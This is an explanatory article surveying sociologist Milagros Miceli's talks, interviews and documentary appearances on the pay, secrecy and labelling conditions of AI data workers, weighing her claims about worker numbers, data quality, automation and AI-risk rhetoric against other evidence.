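# Milagros Miceli's interviews, talks and press appearances on data work

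## Who is Milagros Miceli, and where has she spoken about data work?

Milagros Miceli is an Argentine sociologist and computer scientist who studies the people behind the data AI systems learn from. She first studied sociology and communication science at the University of Buenos Aires. She then earned a bachelor's degree at the University of the Arts, a master's in sociology at Humboldt University and a doctorate in computer science at the Technical University, all in Berlin, according to her biography in the Sundance Institute's *Tackling the Ethics of AI*. She leads the research group "Data, Algorithmic Systems, and Ethics" at the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin centre for research on digital society. According to the institute's *Dr. Milagros Miceli*, her subject is the production of "ground-truth" data, the examples with agreed answers that developers use to train and test a model. She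 is also Research Lead at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, and DAIR's *Milagros Miceli* lists a lectureship at the Technical University.

Miceli has worked with data workers since 2018. In the Weizenbaum Institute's April 2024 interview *Data workers*, she said her interest in them began when she arrived at the institute six years earlier, joining a research group that until then had included only computer scientists.

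### The four kinds of data work

Data work is the human labour of producing, labelling, checking and moderating the data that AI systems and online platforms depend on. Miceli divided it into four kinds of task in *Trabajadores de la inteligencia artificial* (Garabano 2023), a Spanish-language interview with Revista Disputas, a journal at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina. She credited the scheme to the researchers Paola Tubaro, Antonio Casilli and Marion Coville, but she prefers "data generation" to their term "data entry", because "entry" suggests that the data already exist and only need to be typed in. Workers often make the data themselves, for example by uploading selfies, photographing their soap or their toilet, or filming themselves washing their hands.

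Labelling, or annotation, means attaching a category to an image, a text or a sound so that a model can learn from it. Miceli gave the example of a person who labels pictures of kittens all day without knowing what the labels are for. She recalled that in 2019 she asked an Afghan worker in Bulgaria a question that included the term "machine learning". He had never heard the term, though his job was to supply machine learning data.

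Algorithmic verification means checking a system's output. Netflix asks viewers whether a film it recommended was any good, and data workers answer similar questions in bulk, judging whether results are useful, appropriate or related to what the user wanted. The last kind of data work is impersonation, in which a person answers as if they were an AI system. When a chatbot fails, for example, a worker may take over the conversation and keep replying as the bot. Miceli insisted that this happens often.

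These examples are mild, and she chose them for readers new to the subject. The same year, she gave a lecture in Turin, *There Is No “AI” Without Data Work*, with slides that show real assignments. One offers $2.50 for a photograph of the worker's glasses prescription. Another involves sorting texts by how sexually explicit they are.

Content moderation, in which people review and remove violent, abusive or illegal material, overlaps with labelling in practice, though it is not listed separately among the four. Casilli, a sociologist at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, explained in *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South*, an August 2026 broadcast by the American news programme Democracy Now!, that people who flag disturbing material also mark what a model should not learn to reproduce. The same person, he said, may do this for both a social media platform and an AI developer. In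 the Disputas interview, Miceli gave the similar example of workers who read descriptions of abuse, torture and suicide so that ChatGPT would not repeat them to its users.

### Conferences and lecture halls, 2020 to 2023

Miceli first presented her findings to other researchers, in English, at two conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main international society for computer science. The conference on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work and Social Computing (CSCW) brings together people who study how groups use computers to work together. The conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) draws computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists concerned with the harms of automated systems.

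In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, a 2020 CSCW paper that won a best paper award, Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang examined how much of a label comes from the annotator's own judgement and how much from categories that clients and managers impose. At FAccT in 2021, she and five co-authors argued for documenting the choices behind image datasets. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, a 2022 CSCW paper, she and Julian Posada applied the philosopher Michel Foucault's term "dispositif", an arrangement of talk, practices and objects that holds power relations in place, to outsourced data work in Latin America. Miceli lists an honorable mention and awards for methods and impact for that paper, and recorded presentations of both CSCW papers.

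The evidence for this research came from a few places. The Turin slides list an outsourcing company in Argentina, another in Bulgaria, and Syrian workers employed through the Bulgarian firm. She also drew on interviews with managers at other companies and with clients who order data, and on the written instructions that platform workers in Venezuela and employees in Argentina had to follow. This detailed qualitative fieldwork can show how a client's categories reach the person labelling the data, but it was not designed to show how common each arrangement is across the industry.

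Miceli is more critical of the FAccT community than a list of her papers suggests. In the Disputas interview, she objected to focusing only on bias, fairness and transparency because this leaves out the question of power. Fairness and transparency are both in the conference's name, but FAccT does make room for such objections. Its CRAFT track (for "Critiquing and Rethinking Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency") exists to connect the conference with journalists, organisers, artists and other outsiders. Miceli's list of talks includes a June 2023 CRAFT session on crowdsourced data. FAccT names five organisers, all from Google Research, and describes a panel discussion followed by group work, so she was probably a panellist.

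She had already spoken to a much larger crowd on 17 March 2023, at DAIR's online event Stochastic Parrots Day. The event marked the second anniversary of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper that had warned about the risks of ever larger language models. Gebru organised it with two of her co-authors, Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender, according to DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day Reading List*. It had 3,300 attendees, according to DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day*. Miceli was on a panel about worker exploitation, data theft and the centralization of power, according to her own list. The audience traded reading tips in a public chat, which suggests they already cared about the criticism of AI, although nobody needed a university post to join.

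Twelve days later she gave a talk in Spanish, *Poder y sesgos en el trabajo de datos* ("power and biases in data work"; A+ Alliance, 2023), to the Latin American and Caribbean hub of a feminist AI research network. She had also published an essay, *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, with Gebru and Adrienne Williams, a researcher and former Amazon delivery driver. It appeared in the American magazine Noema in October 2022, and the Argentine group DataGénero published a Spanish version in 2023.

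Her university lectures that year reached students and academics outside her own field, in person and sometimes by video link. Researchers and companies had spent a decade trying to remove data workers' personal bias from datasets. At the Polytechnic of Turin on 14 June, she suggested starting instead by studying the labour itself and the unequal power within it. The abstract in Centro Nexa's announcement of the lecture, *Milagros Miceli* (2023), is in English, and so are her slides.

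On 24 October she spoke at John Cabot University, an American university in Rome. She opened with TIME magazine's January 2023 report that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers on less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. According to John Cabot University's *JCU Welcomes Milagros Miceli for a Talk on Ethical AI*, she called it ironic that companies exploit people to make a product safer. She told the students that data is not something that "hangs from a tree". The article also lists the four kinds of task, but the first is again "data entry", either because she simplified or because the writer did. Miceli had used "data generation" on her slides in June, so the older term probably doesn't mean she had changed her mind.

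Miceli also spoke at a conference of the DGTF, the German society for design theory and research. The speaker page, *Dr. Milagros Miceli*, describes her fieldwork and her attempts to involve data workers in AI research. Involving data workers soon became her main interest.

### After the launch of the Data Workers' Inquiry, 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 Miceli and her colleagues launched the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers research and publish on their own workplaces. Data Workers' Inquiry's *The Team* describes it as a joint project of DAIR, the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University, led by Miceli. TIME later wrote that she changed her method because she grew uncomfortable that her work was earning praise while "nothing was changing" for the people she studied. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Milagros Miceli among TIME’s 100 Most Influential People in Artificial Intelligence*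 (2025) reproduces the passage.

The launch changed her public role. She had mostly appeared as a scholar reporting on other people's work, but now she often introduced the project and shared the stage with its authors, who could speak for themselves. The April 2024 interview, which the institute published shortly before the launch, was part of this move towards a general readership. The institute reports that the international press took notice of the project after the launch.

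Miceli's audience also includes legislators. In 2024 she, Tubaro, Casilli and three co-authors wrote *Who trains the data for European artificial intelligence?* for The Left, a political group in the European Parliament. According to her Sundance biography, parliaments often consult her and invite her to testify. Because the report was written for a sympathetic group, its reception there is little evidence of how a divided parliament would respond to the same argument.

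### TIME's list and the documentaries, 2025 and 2026

On 28 August 2025 the Weizenbaum Institute announced that TIME had put Miceli on its annual list of the 100 most influential people in AI. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025) groups its choices into leaders, innovators, shapers and thinkers. Miceli is among the shapers, with the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Fei-Fei Li and the investor Peter Thiel. The leaders include Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose contractors in Kenya she had discussed in Rome. TIME's editors and reporters make the selection after asking experts and industry leaders for recommendations, so a place on the list reflects editorial attention, not an assessment of whether her claims are right. The list did bring data work to readers who would never read computing conference papers, and organisers and journalists have mentioned it when introducing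 her ever since.

In the same announcement, the institute invited the public to an event on 17 September 2025, with a keynote by Miceli and a panel of data workers.

Film has probably given her the widest audience. *In the Belly of AI* (originally *Les Sacrifiés de l'IA*) is a French documentary about the human and environmental costs of AI. Henri Poulain directed it and wrote it with Casilli and Julien Goetz. INDL-8's *In the Belly of AI*, the programme entry for a screening at a conference on digital labour, lists France Télévisions as the original broadcaster, English as the main language, and running times of 90 and 52 minutes. The film was produced in 2024, before the TIME list. In *Watch The Trailer Of Our New Documentary*, Casilli (2024) announced a preview at Churchill College, Cambridge, that November, a 2025 release, and plans for the BBC to distribute the film in Britain. Casilli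 (2025) reported that it had won the 2025 URTI Grand Prix, an international prize for television documentaries.

Miceli has two lines in the trailer. In one, she cites a World Bank report as saying there are between 150 million and 430 million data workers. The World Bank was actually estimating online gig workers, people who find paid tasks over the internet, so the range suggests a very large workforce but is not a count of data workers. When Democracy Now! played the trailer in August 2026, the presenter said she did not know how many of them did data work. Casilli replied that he was "a bit suspicious" of the estimates, though he put the number at probably 160 million in 2021 and thought it had grown since.

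In the film's publicity, the film-makers also ask whether these workers are collateral damage of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Miceli does not touch on this question in either of her lines in the trailer.

She appears in a second documentary, Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026. Adams (2026), in *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary*, describes it as a 110-minute essay film about the ideas of human intelligence from which AI grew. Sundance followed the film with a recorded panel for filmmakers on international labour issues. Miceli was on the panel with three people who have done data work or moderation: Krystal Kauffman from the United States, and Richard Mathenge and Mophat Okinyi from Kenya.

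Miceli is based in Berlin but does not always speak in German there. Her session with the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer on 20 May 2026 at re:publica, the city's annual festival on digital society, was in English, as re:publica's *Milagros Miceli* shows. The Weizenbaum Institute publishes its news in German and English.

Of Miceli's appearances, a public lecture in Buenos Aires in late 2025 was reported furthest from its original audience. The Argentine newspaper Ámbito covered it, and the South Korean press picked up the story from Ámbito. Asia Business Daily's *The Dark Side of the AI Industry* introduced her as a member of the TIME list and quoted her at length in English. Those quotations had passed through an Argentine reporter, a Korean newsroom and at least one translation, so they are a more reliable guide to her themes than to her exact words.

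## What does she say about data workers' conditions, and how do they affect AI?

Miceli gives two reasons for improving data workers' conditions. The first is decency towards people who do work that nobody else wants to do. The second, which she described to Garabano in 2023 as a little more selfish, is that better conditions would produce better data, so even someone who cared only about technical progress should want them. She described the conditions most fully in two 2024 interviews, the April one with the Weizenbaum Institute and Dachwitz's *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*. The German news site netzpolitik.org published the latter in July, on the day the Data Workers' Inquiry launched.

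### Pay, contracts and secrecy

Many data workers find their tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where clients post small jobs. They earn a few cents per completed task, however long it takes, and nothing for reading the instructions. Miceli has seen instructions of up to 90 pages, and says the best-paid tasks usually have the longer ones. Many platforms post tasks only in English, so a Spanish speaker in Venezuela has to translate them first, also without pay. She calls this a form of wage theft. Workers in Germany and Venezuela may also be paid different rates for the same task because of where they live.

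A client who dislikes the results can reject them in bulk, pay nothing and keep the data. Miceli says the reasons for these "mass rejections" are completely arbitrary. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) describes another way workers lose money. Three platforms that operate in Venezuela pay out only once a worker has earned 5 to 12 dollars, and if they ban a worker before that point, the worker loses the balance. A worker called Juan said his platform locked him out despite a high accuracy score and never told him why. He opened a new account and worked for another week, and the platform banned him again without paying.

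Most data workers also sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Miceli told Dachwitz that some had not sought psychological or legal help because they were told this would break the agreement. In a film clip that Democracy Now! broadcast, Faustine Makira, a former data worker in Kenya, says she believed she would go to jail for more than ten years if she named her clients.

Miceli gives hourly wages "as low as 2 USD in Kenya or 1.7 USD in Argentina". The Kenyan figure is close to the one TIME reported in January 2023 for OpenAI's Kenyan workers. The Argentine figure comes from her own fieldwork at a data company in Buenos Aires, which paid its staff $1.70 an hour in 2019, five years before the interview. That was the legal minimum wage at the time, but *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports that it left them far below the poverty line in a year of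 about 54% inflation. The staff did receive a regular salary with benefits, so although the figure is good evidence of low pay, it gives little support to her claim in the same answer that most data workers are paid by the task and have no labour rights.

Pay on MTurk is similar. *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* cites an estimate that the median worker there earns about $2 an hour, after accounting for rejected work and unpaid time spent searching for tasks.

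Miceli objects when people describe data work as a hobby or a source of pocket money. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of four countries, supports her objection in the case of Venezuela. Platform data work was the main source of income for three quarters of the Venezuelan workers in the study. The worldwide evidence is more mixed. A World Bank survey found that online work was the main occupation of one in three online gig workers, and a secondary or occasional one for the rest.

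### OpenAI and Sama, and the Syrian annotators

Miceli considers outsourcing the main problem because it leaves nobody responsible when a worker is harmed. Her standard example is Sama's work for OpenAI in Kenya. According to a passage she showed on a slide in Turin, OpenAI began sending the firm tens of thousands of pieces of text in November 2021, some of them graphic accounts of abuse and violence. In April 2024 she said she was working with five of the people who had done this job. They had told her that post-traumatic stress kept them from returning to it or finding other work.

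By her account, when the workers demanded compensation, Sama said the texts they had read came from OpenAI, and OpenAI said it had hired Sama and did not know the workers. She was paraphrasing, so this is weak evidence of the companies' exact positions. But her point holds even if both answers were true, because each company could still refer the workers to the other, leaving them with nobody to claim from. She did not discuss whether a court would accept either answer.

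Her other example is of refugees from the war in Syria. She told Dachwitz that they had labelled satellite images of what they suspected was their own region, for use in surveillance drones. Their knowledge of the place made them useful, and their work helped improve the kind of technology that had contributed to driving them out.

She did not name the employer, but it was probably the company in Sofia, Bulgaria, where she did fieldwork in 2019. Her Turin slides list Syrian workers at that company, and Miceli and colleagues mention satellite images among its projects. They do not say what the images were for, and they had signed an NDA that covered the company's clients. The workers often did not know the purpose of their tasks. Miceli's article about Syrian data workers in the magazine UntoldMag is titled "I hope this isn't for weapons." The case is strong evidence that workers had to guess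 what they were helping to build, but the public evidence for the drones is much weaker because it rests on her word.

### How many data workers are there?

Miceli told Dachwitz that, according to the World Bank, there are between 154 million and 435 million data workers. In April she had given rounded figures and said the real number was probably not far off. But the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) counts all online gig workers, including freelance designers and translators, and has no separate figure for data workers.

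The two ends of the range come from different methods. For the lower one, the bank's team collected counts of registered users from platforms' websites and other sources, estimated them from web traffic where a platform published none, and corrected for people with accounts on several platforms. This gave 154 million people, many of whom had done little or no work since signing up. The team put the number of active workers at 52 million in one passage and 60 million in another.

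The upper figure extrapolates from an online survey in 17 low- and middle-income countries, with 7,015 complete responses, 956 of them from online gig workers. Respondents reported whether they had done any short online tasks or jobs through a website or app in the past year. Miceli's figure is therefore too broad, because it would count someone who had sold a single logo, but also too narrow, because it would probably leave out a full-time employee of Sama, whose pay isn't arranged by a platform.

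The team also compared its survey with estimates based on Vietnam's official labour force data. For people whose main work was online gigs, the results were fairly close in both Vietnam and the Philippines. When occasional workers were included, the survey's estimate was more than four times the one based on official data, so the upper end may be far too high. Datta, Chen and colleagues (2023), who wrote the bank's summary, say there are no reliable data sources on the size of this workforce.

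Nobody knows what share of these people do data work. The bank cites an older estimate that the online gig market was worth $2 billion in 2013, of which only $0.1 billion went to "microwork", the very small tasks that include much data work. But revenue is a poor guide to the number of workers when each task pays cents, and the market has changed since then. Casilli (2023) wrote in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* that online gig work was shifting towards such tasks and machine learning. A safer claim than Miceli's would be that tens of millions of people actively do online gig work, that an unknown share of them are data workers, and that outsourcing companies employ additional data workers.

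She also said that the United States has more data workers than any other single country, although most live in the Global South. The bank's survey doesn't support her claim about the United States. Its total of 435 million online gig workers falls by 152 million, to 283 million, when China is left out, while the team assumed only 22 million in the United States.

### Is the pay good by local standards?

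Two dollars an hour can be good pay where other jobs pay less, and some of the best evidence for this objection comes from Miceli's own studies. The Venezuelan workers Miceli and Posada interviewed earned about $20 a week on average when, by the workers' account, the minimum wage was about $1 a month. They earned it in dollars, which hold their value better than the bolívar. At the Buenos Aires company, which the paper calls Alamo, everyone interviewed was satisfied because the job was better than their previous work. A worker named Nati said she now had "a desk, a future". In Sofia, where freelancers were paid per picture, most were content with the pay and flexible hours but wanted steadier work.

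However, these workers were comparing the job with very poor alternatives, and Alamo deliberately hired people in that position. A project manager explained that the company recruited in slums and preferred to turn down applicants who might find work elsewhere. Alamo presented this as a social mission, and it may well have been one, but it also gave the company workers who had few other job options.

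Miceli says we should stop asking whether $2 is a lot of money in Kenya or Venezuela, and ask why companies with billions in revenue do not pay more. This judges pay by what the client could afford rather than what the worker could earn elsewhere, which is a reasonable way to ask how the gains should be divided. But she also says clients need labour to be "available and cheap", so higher pay in one country might lead them to move the work to another. She does not discuss this in either interview.

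The local comparison also matters for her second argument, because the better a job is than the alternatives, the more a worker has to lose by annoying the client. Olivia, a Venezuelan with diabetes, was unlikely to dispute an instruction because she paid for her insulin out of her platform earnings and had no other income.

### From restricted workers to worse data

Miceli told the Weizenbaum Institute that when she began this research, labour sociologists typically studied wages without asking how pay affected the data. Computer scientists studied the data and saw data labellers as a source of bias. Her argument connects the labellers' wages to the data they produce.

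Labelling often requires interpretation, and people interpret things differently. In 2019 Christoph Hube and colleagues argued that workers with extreme opinions can produce biased labels, and that reducing this bias is crucial for better data. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (2021), Miceli, Posada and Yang use the Hube paper as an example of a large body of research that, they argue, makes three assumptions: that each item has a true label, that workers are free enough to depart from it, and that workers' own judgement makes the data worse.

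If you accept those assumptions, it makes sense to leave workers as little room for judgement as possible. To study how this works in practice, Miceli and Posada collected 210 instruction documents between 2019 and 2021, carried out 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients, and observed the work at Alamo and on the three platforms. They found the Venezuelan workers through Facebook and Discord groups and then through those workers' contacts, so they probably missed isolated workers.

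On the platforms, workers could choose only from a fixed list of labels. In Turin, Miceli showed a screen from a task in which workers guess the age of people in pictures, from "baby" to "senior", for $0.55 per thousand tasks. Software scored workers' accuracy by showing them the same item twice, by comparing their answers with labels the client already had, and sometimes by treating the most common answer as the correct one. The instructions included a warning that inaccurate workers would lose access to the task. A trainer told one woman that she had to "think like a machine and not like a human" to succeed.

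These workers cannot easily correct a client's mistake. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan who had to label hateful posts, thought "kick the latinos out" was plainly hateful. He said the client's standard did not count it as hateful, and that workers who disagreed had the item marked wrong. In another project, on street scenes, the client at first had no label for people lying on the ground and had to revise the instructions. Workers often notice such gaps, but two of the three platforms gave them no way to tell the client. Juan said that asking a question in his platform's official chat could get someone banned.

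Companies also have a technical reason for keeping workers apart. Casilli explained on Democracy Now! that the designers of AI models worry workers who discuss their tasks could coordinate their answers and introduce bias. The worry is reasonable, because agreement is stronger evidence when people reach their answers independently. But the scoring system undermines that independence anyway. Miceli and Posada found workers sharing guides that helped them match the majority's answers and avoid a ban.

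She concludes that the data get worse because the client loses what the workers know. She told the Weizenbaum Institute that workers with more room to deliberate and talk to each other would produce better data.

### Who decides what counts as bias?

Miceli also rejects the idea that data can be free of bias. One slide in her Turin lecture has only the words "worker bias", and the next reads "whose bias?"

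Miceli and colleagues explain this with a case from 2015, when Facebook cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous users in North America because its software did not recognise their names as real. A bias researcher might add more Indigenous names to the training data. They agree that this would not be wrong, but it leaves open who decides what a real name is and whether Facebook needs such a policy at all. Calling data "biased" in the usual sense requires a correct version to compare it with, and somebody has to choose that version. They conclude that all data are biased and that the important question is who has the power to set the categories.

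This is persuasive for names, race or hate speech, where the categories are social conventions. It is less persuasive for whether a photograph contains a police car, because that label can be factually wrong, and comparing workers' answers will catch some of the errors. The authors claim only that work on bias is insufficient, not that it is useless.

Miceli and colleagues did the fieldwork behind the claim for their 2020 study. They spent several weeks at the companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia and carried out 24 interviews, some with managers and AI developers. In one Sofia project, annotators labeled faces by sex, age group and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". There was no category for people from the Middle East, where nearly all of the company's workers came from. When the researchers asked how anyone could tell from a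 photograph that a woman was over 65, the annotator in charge zoomed in on her face and said everything was clear.

In Buenos Aires, a client let annotators create their own categories for vehicles at a petrol station. The annotators found this uncomfortable and tried to guess what the client would want. Miceli and her colleagues conclude that clients impose their categories so thoroughly that workers take them to be natural. That may be right, but a simpler explanation could also be that most of the labels were easy and clear instructions made the job less tiring. Several workers said that clear instructions helped. The interviews in Sofia can't settle the question because many of the annotators spoke too little English to explain themselves in depth.

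### Would better pay produce better data?

People mean different things by "better" data, which is part of the difficulty. At both companies, quality meant doing what the client expected, and by that standard restricting workers may well improve the data. Miceli means data that also reflect what the workers know and are fair to the people the system will be used to judge. Gonzalo's example shows that a dataset can meet the client's expectations and still fall short of Miceli's standard.

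Evidence that better pay produces better data, even by the client's standard, is mixed. The AI developers whom Miceli and Posada interviewed all said that outsourcing companies cost more than platforms and deliver better data, but they credited stable teams and direct contact with managers, so higher wages may not be the cause. Miceli and Posada also cite a 2015 study of American and Indian MTurk workers by Leib Litman and colleagues as evidence that cheap labour goes with poorer data. A later review, *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, cites Litman and colleagues for the finding that payment does not generally affect internal consistency, meaning how well a person's answers to related questions fit together. The review also reports that several other teams found that financial incentives did not improve accuracy.

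*Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* found that pay on MTurk affected whether workers were satisfied and stayed in the study, but not how well they performed. Its explanation is that workers were careful even for very low pay because clients could reject careless work. This complicates Miceli's argument because the threat of rejection she objects to seems to keep quality up, though it also supports her description of that threat.

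Some workers report the opposite. In *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, one says that people rush underpaid tasks and take care over well-paid ones. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which people corrected labels suggested by an AI system, paying for performance made no significant difference. Participants were only 31% accurate on errors that required a real understanding of the rules. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of methods for measuring agreement between annotators, reports that bonuses can help on some tasks, that strict time limits reduce performance, and that long sessions without breaks make answers less consistent. On this evidence, her case for time, rest and clear explanations looks stronger than her case for pay alone.

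In April 2024 Miceli told the Weizenbaum Institute that her team was trying to measure whether models perform better when workers earn more, get instructions in their own language, and are employed directly by a company. She said she wanted figures because few engineers or AI companies read or trust qualitative research. As of December 2026 the team does not appear to have published any results. Most of the studies above tested small changes in pay, often among people answering surveys, which is very different from giving a Venezuelan annotator a steady wage and instructions in Spanish.

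## What does she say about AI hype, extinction risk and the automation of data work?

Miceli argues for treating data workers better on the assumption that AI developers will keep needing them. AI hype, which overstates what AI systems do or how little they rely on people, suggests that developers will soon stop needing these workers. She replies that people do much of the work companies present as automatic, that demand for these people is growing, and that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from them. She often makes these claims together, but they need different evidence, and some are stronger than others.

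### How much of "autonomous" AI is people?

*The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, by Williams, Miceli and Gebru, traces the industry's dependence on data workers back to ImageNet, a collection of pictures released in 2009 by the computer scientist Jia Deng and his collaborators. Deng's team took the pictures from the internet and paid people on MTurk to label them. With the work split among a thousand people, a university could afford to have a million pictures labelled. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won a contest built on ImageNet by a wide margin, and its method, deep learning, soon became mainstream.

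This history shows that developers needed people to make their systems, but not that people are still doing the work when a customer uses one. As evidence of that, Williams and colleagues write in the essay that start-ups hire people to pose as chatbots because investors press them to put AI in their products. They cite a survey of 2,830 European AI start-ups by the London investment firm MMC Ventures, which found that 40% did not use AI in a meaningful way. But a start-up without meaningful AI may run ordinary software, so we can't infer from the survey how many had people posing as chatbots. MMC also published it in 2019, before OpenAI and its rivals made capable chatbots easy to rent.

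The essay also counts Amazon's warehouse staff and delivery drivers among the workers behind AI. Williams and many other drivers buckled their seat belts behind their backs, because fastening a belt up to 300 times a day put them behind schedule and the monitoring system registered only that the belt was buckled. These workers supply data to Amazon, but customers would still need their parcels if Amazon collected none. Including them makes the workforce behind AI look larger than the number of people who do data work.

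Miceli discussed the hidden workforce again in June 2025 on the podcast *Life with Machines*. Thurston introduced her episode with the line that some workers are "pretending to be the AI you think you're talking to". The wording comes from the show's notes, but it matches what Miceli had told Garabano two years earlier.

Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who labelled data at Sama and then took a second job as a "chat moderator", gives a detailed account of work like this in *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy* (2025), an essay that Miceli helped edit for the Data Workers' Inquiry. He describes playing three to five invented people at a time. On one day he might be Jessica, a 24-year-old student from California, and Joe, a 30-year-old man from Florida. Paying users flirted with these characters and told them about their divorces and their fear of dying alone. Several workers shared each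 character, so Asia read the earlier messages before replying to keep the user from noticing the change. Because of an NDA, he could not tell his wife, who thought he was fixing servers.

404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes this job as "the human labor behind AI sex bots". Asia is less certain. In his preface he writes that much of his work involved impersonating and training AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, but later in the essay he says only that he came to suspect this and that the company never clarified it. He suspected it partly because users sometimes asked if he was real, or set him questions that seemed designed to catch a bot. The smooth handovers between workers also made him think that another system sat between him and the user. In his introduction on the project's website, he again says only that he "began to suspect" he was helping to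 train AI companions.

The simpler explanation, that the company was selling conversations with invented humans, fits most of the details. The characters had human ages, jobs and home states. A user who knew they were buying a chatbot would have had little reason to test whether it was one. The platform also periodically checked that its workers were not bots. This makes sense if it was promising customers a person, but a company collecting human messages to train a chatbot would want the same check. During one check, Asia panicked and defended himself as a "real woman" instead of saying that he was human. His essay is strong evidence that the job harmed him and deceived users, but weak evidence that companies pass people off as AI.

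Workers posing as AI also can't explain most of the AI people now use, since no hidden workforce could type ChatGPT's answers within seconds for everyone who asks. Miceli is right that developers relied on a great deal of human work to build these systems and that people still check and correct them, but that doesn't mean the systems do little by themselves.

### Will AI developers keep needing data workers?

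In April 2024 Miceli told the Weizenbaum Institute that data workers' tasks may change but the need for the workers is growing. In July 2025 Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all human labour, published "Sweatshop data is over", an essay arguing nearly the opposite. Perrigo (2025), who also broke the story of OpenAI's Kenyan workers, asked Miceli about the subject in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, an issue of TIME's AI newsletter.

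Mechanize argues that models no longer need people to teach them things like how to tell a cat from a dog. Earlier systems needed many labelled examples to learn this, and companies bought the labels where labour was cheap. According to Mechanize, developers now want data from highly skilled specialists, who won't accept poverty wages. Some of these specialists help build software environments in which a model attempts problems in coding, science or mathematics and learns from whether its answers pass an automatic check. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It takes inspiration from AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind system that became superhuman at chess and Go by playing millions of games against itself.

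Perrigo agreed that the big money had moved to expert data. He also listed Mechanize among the companies competing for that money, so Mechanize had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

Miceli replied that she and her colleagues did not see the number of data workers falling. "Quite the opposite," she said. They saw a lot of algorithmic verification, done by "the same workers" who had already worked in content moderation and data labelling. Perrigo noted that Meta and TikTok still relied on thousands of contractors to remove harmful posts, and that other low-paid tasks were booming in countries such as Kenya, the Philippines and India.

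Both sides can be right, because low-paid workers' share of spending can fall while their hours rise. For example, a developer might spend $10 million one year on labelling at $2 an hour, which buys 5 million hours. The next year it might spend $100 million, with $80 million going to experts at $100 an hour and $20 million to workers at $2 an hour. The low-paid workers' share of the budget would fall from all of it to a fifth, but their hours would double to 10 million, while the experts would work only 800,000 hours. Social media companies also need moderators regardless of what AI developers want to buy.

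However, Miceli was describing what she had observed and gave no count. If the same people move from labelling to verification, that shows they still have work, but not that their numbers have grown. A researcher who finds workers through their jobs and online groups may also miss those who have lost their work and left. According to Thurston's notes, the workforce is "growing exponentially". Miceli had used the same word in April 2024, when she cited the World Bank on the past decade, but the bank's estimates cover online gig workers in general.

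The evidence since then is patchy. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had laid off about 500 people from its data annotation team, most of them generalists, while planning to expand its specialist team tenfold. That is the change Mechanize had described, but it happened at one company, and many of these workers were in the United States and earned far more than the people Miceli studies.

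There are better figures for call centres, a neighbouring industry in which some of the same outsourcing companies operate. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026) put worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the Philippines, however, the industry association says that contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026). A researcher working only in Manila might see growth while the worldwide total fell. The same could be true of data work, but nobody has published figures that would settle it.

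Miceli's prediction looks weakest for verification. Developers already use models to grade other models' answers, and as systems take on harder work, fewer people without specialist training can tell whether the result is correct. Some of her own material also suggests that certain jobs will disappear. Williams and colleagues write that Amazon's workers supply data for robots and self-driving cars that may one day replace them, and Asia believed he was "training my own replacement". As Miceli says, companies can create new kinds of tasks while machines take over old ones, but the workforce will survive only if companies keep doing so.

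### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. In 2022 Williams and colleagues argued that superintelligent machines with their own agency were "far from reality", and that the idea distracted the public from the exploited workers behind existing systems. They wrote this a few months after a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient. However, a system that isn't sentient could still do great damage.

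In April 2024, Miceli told the Weizenbaum Institute that she saw little hope in the "fake crocodile tears" of Elon Musk, Sam Altman "and the whole bunch". She said they lament the existential risks of AI and then block every attempt at effective, independent regulation.

OpenAI's record gives her considerable support. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied the European Union to soften parts of its AI Act while Altman publicly called for regulation. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Altman had asked the US Senate in May 2023 to license powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned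 against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The act passed anyway and will make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Musk, one of the two men she named, fits her description less well. He publicly supported SB 1047 even though it would probably have applied to xAI, so her phrase "every attempt" was soon too strong for him. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

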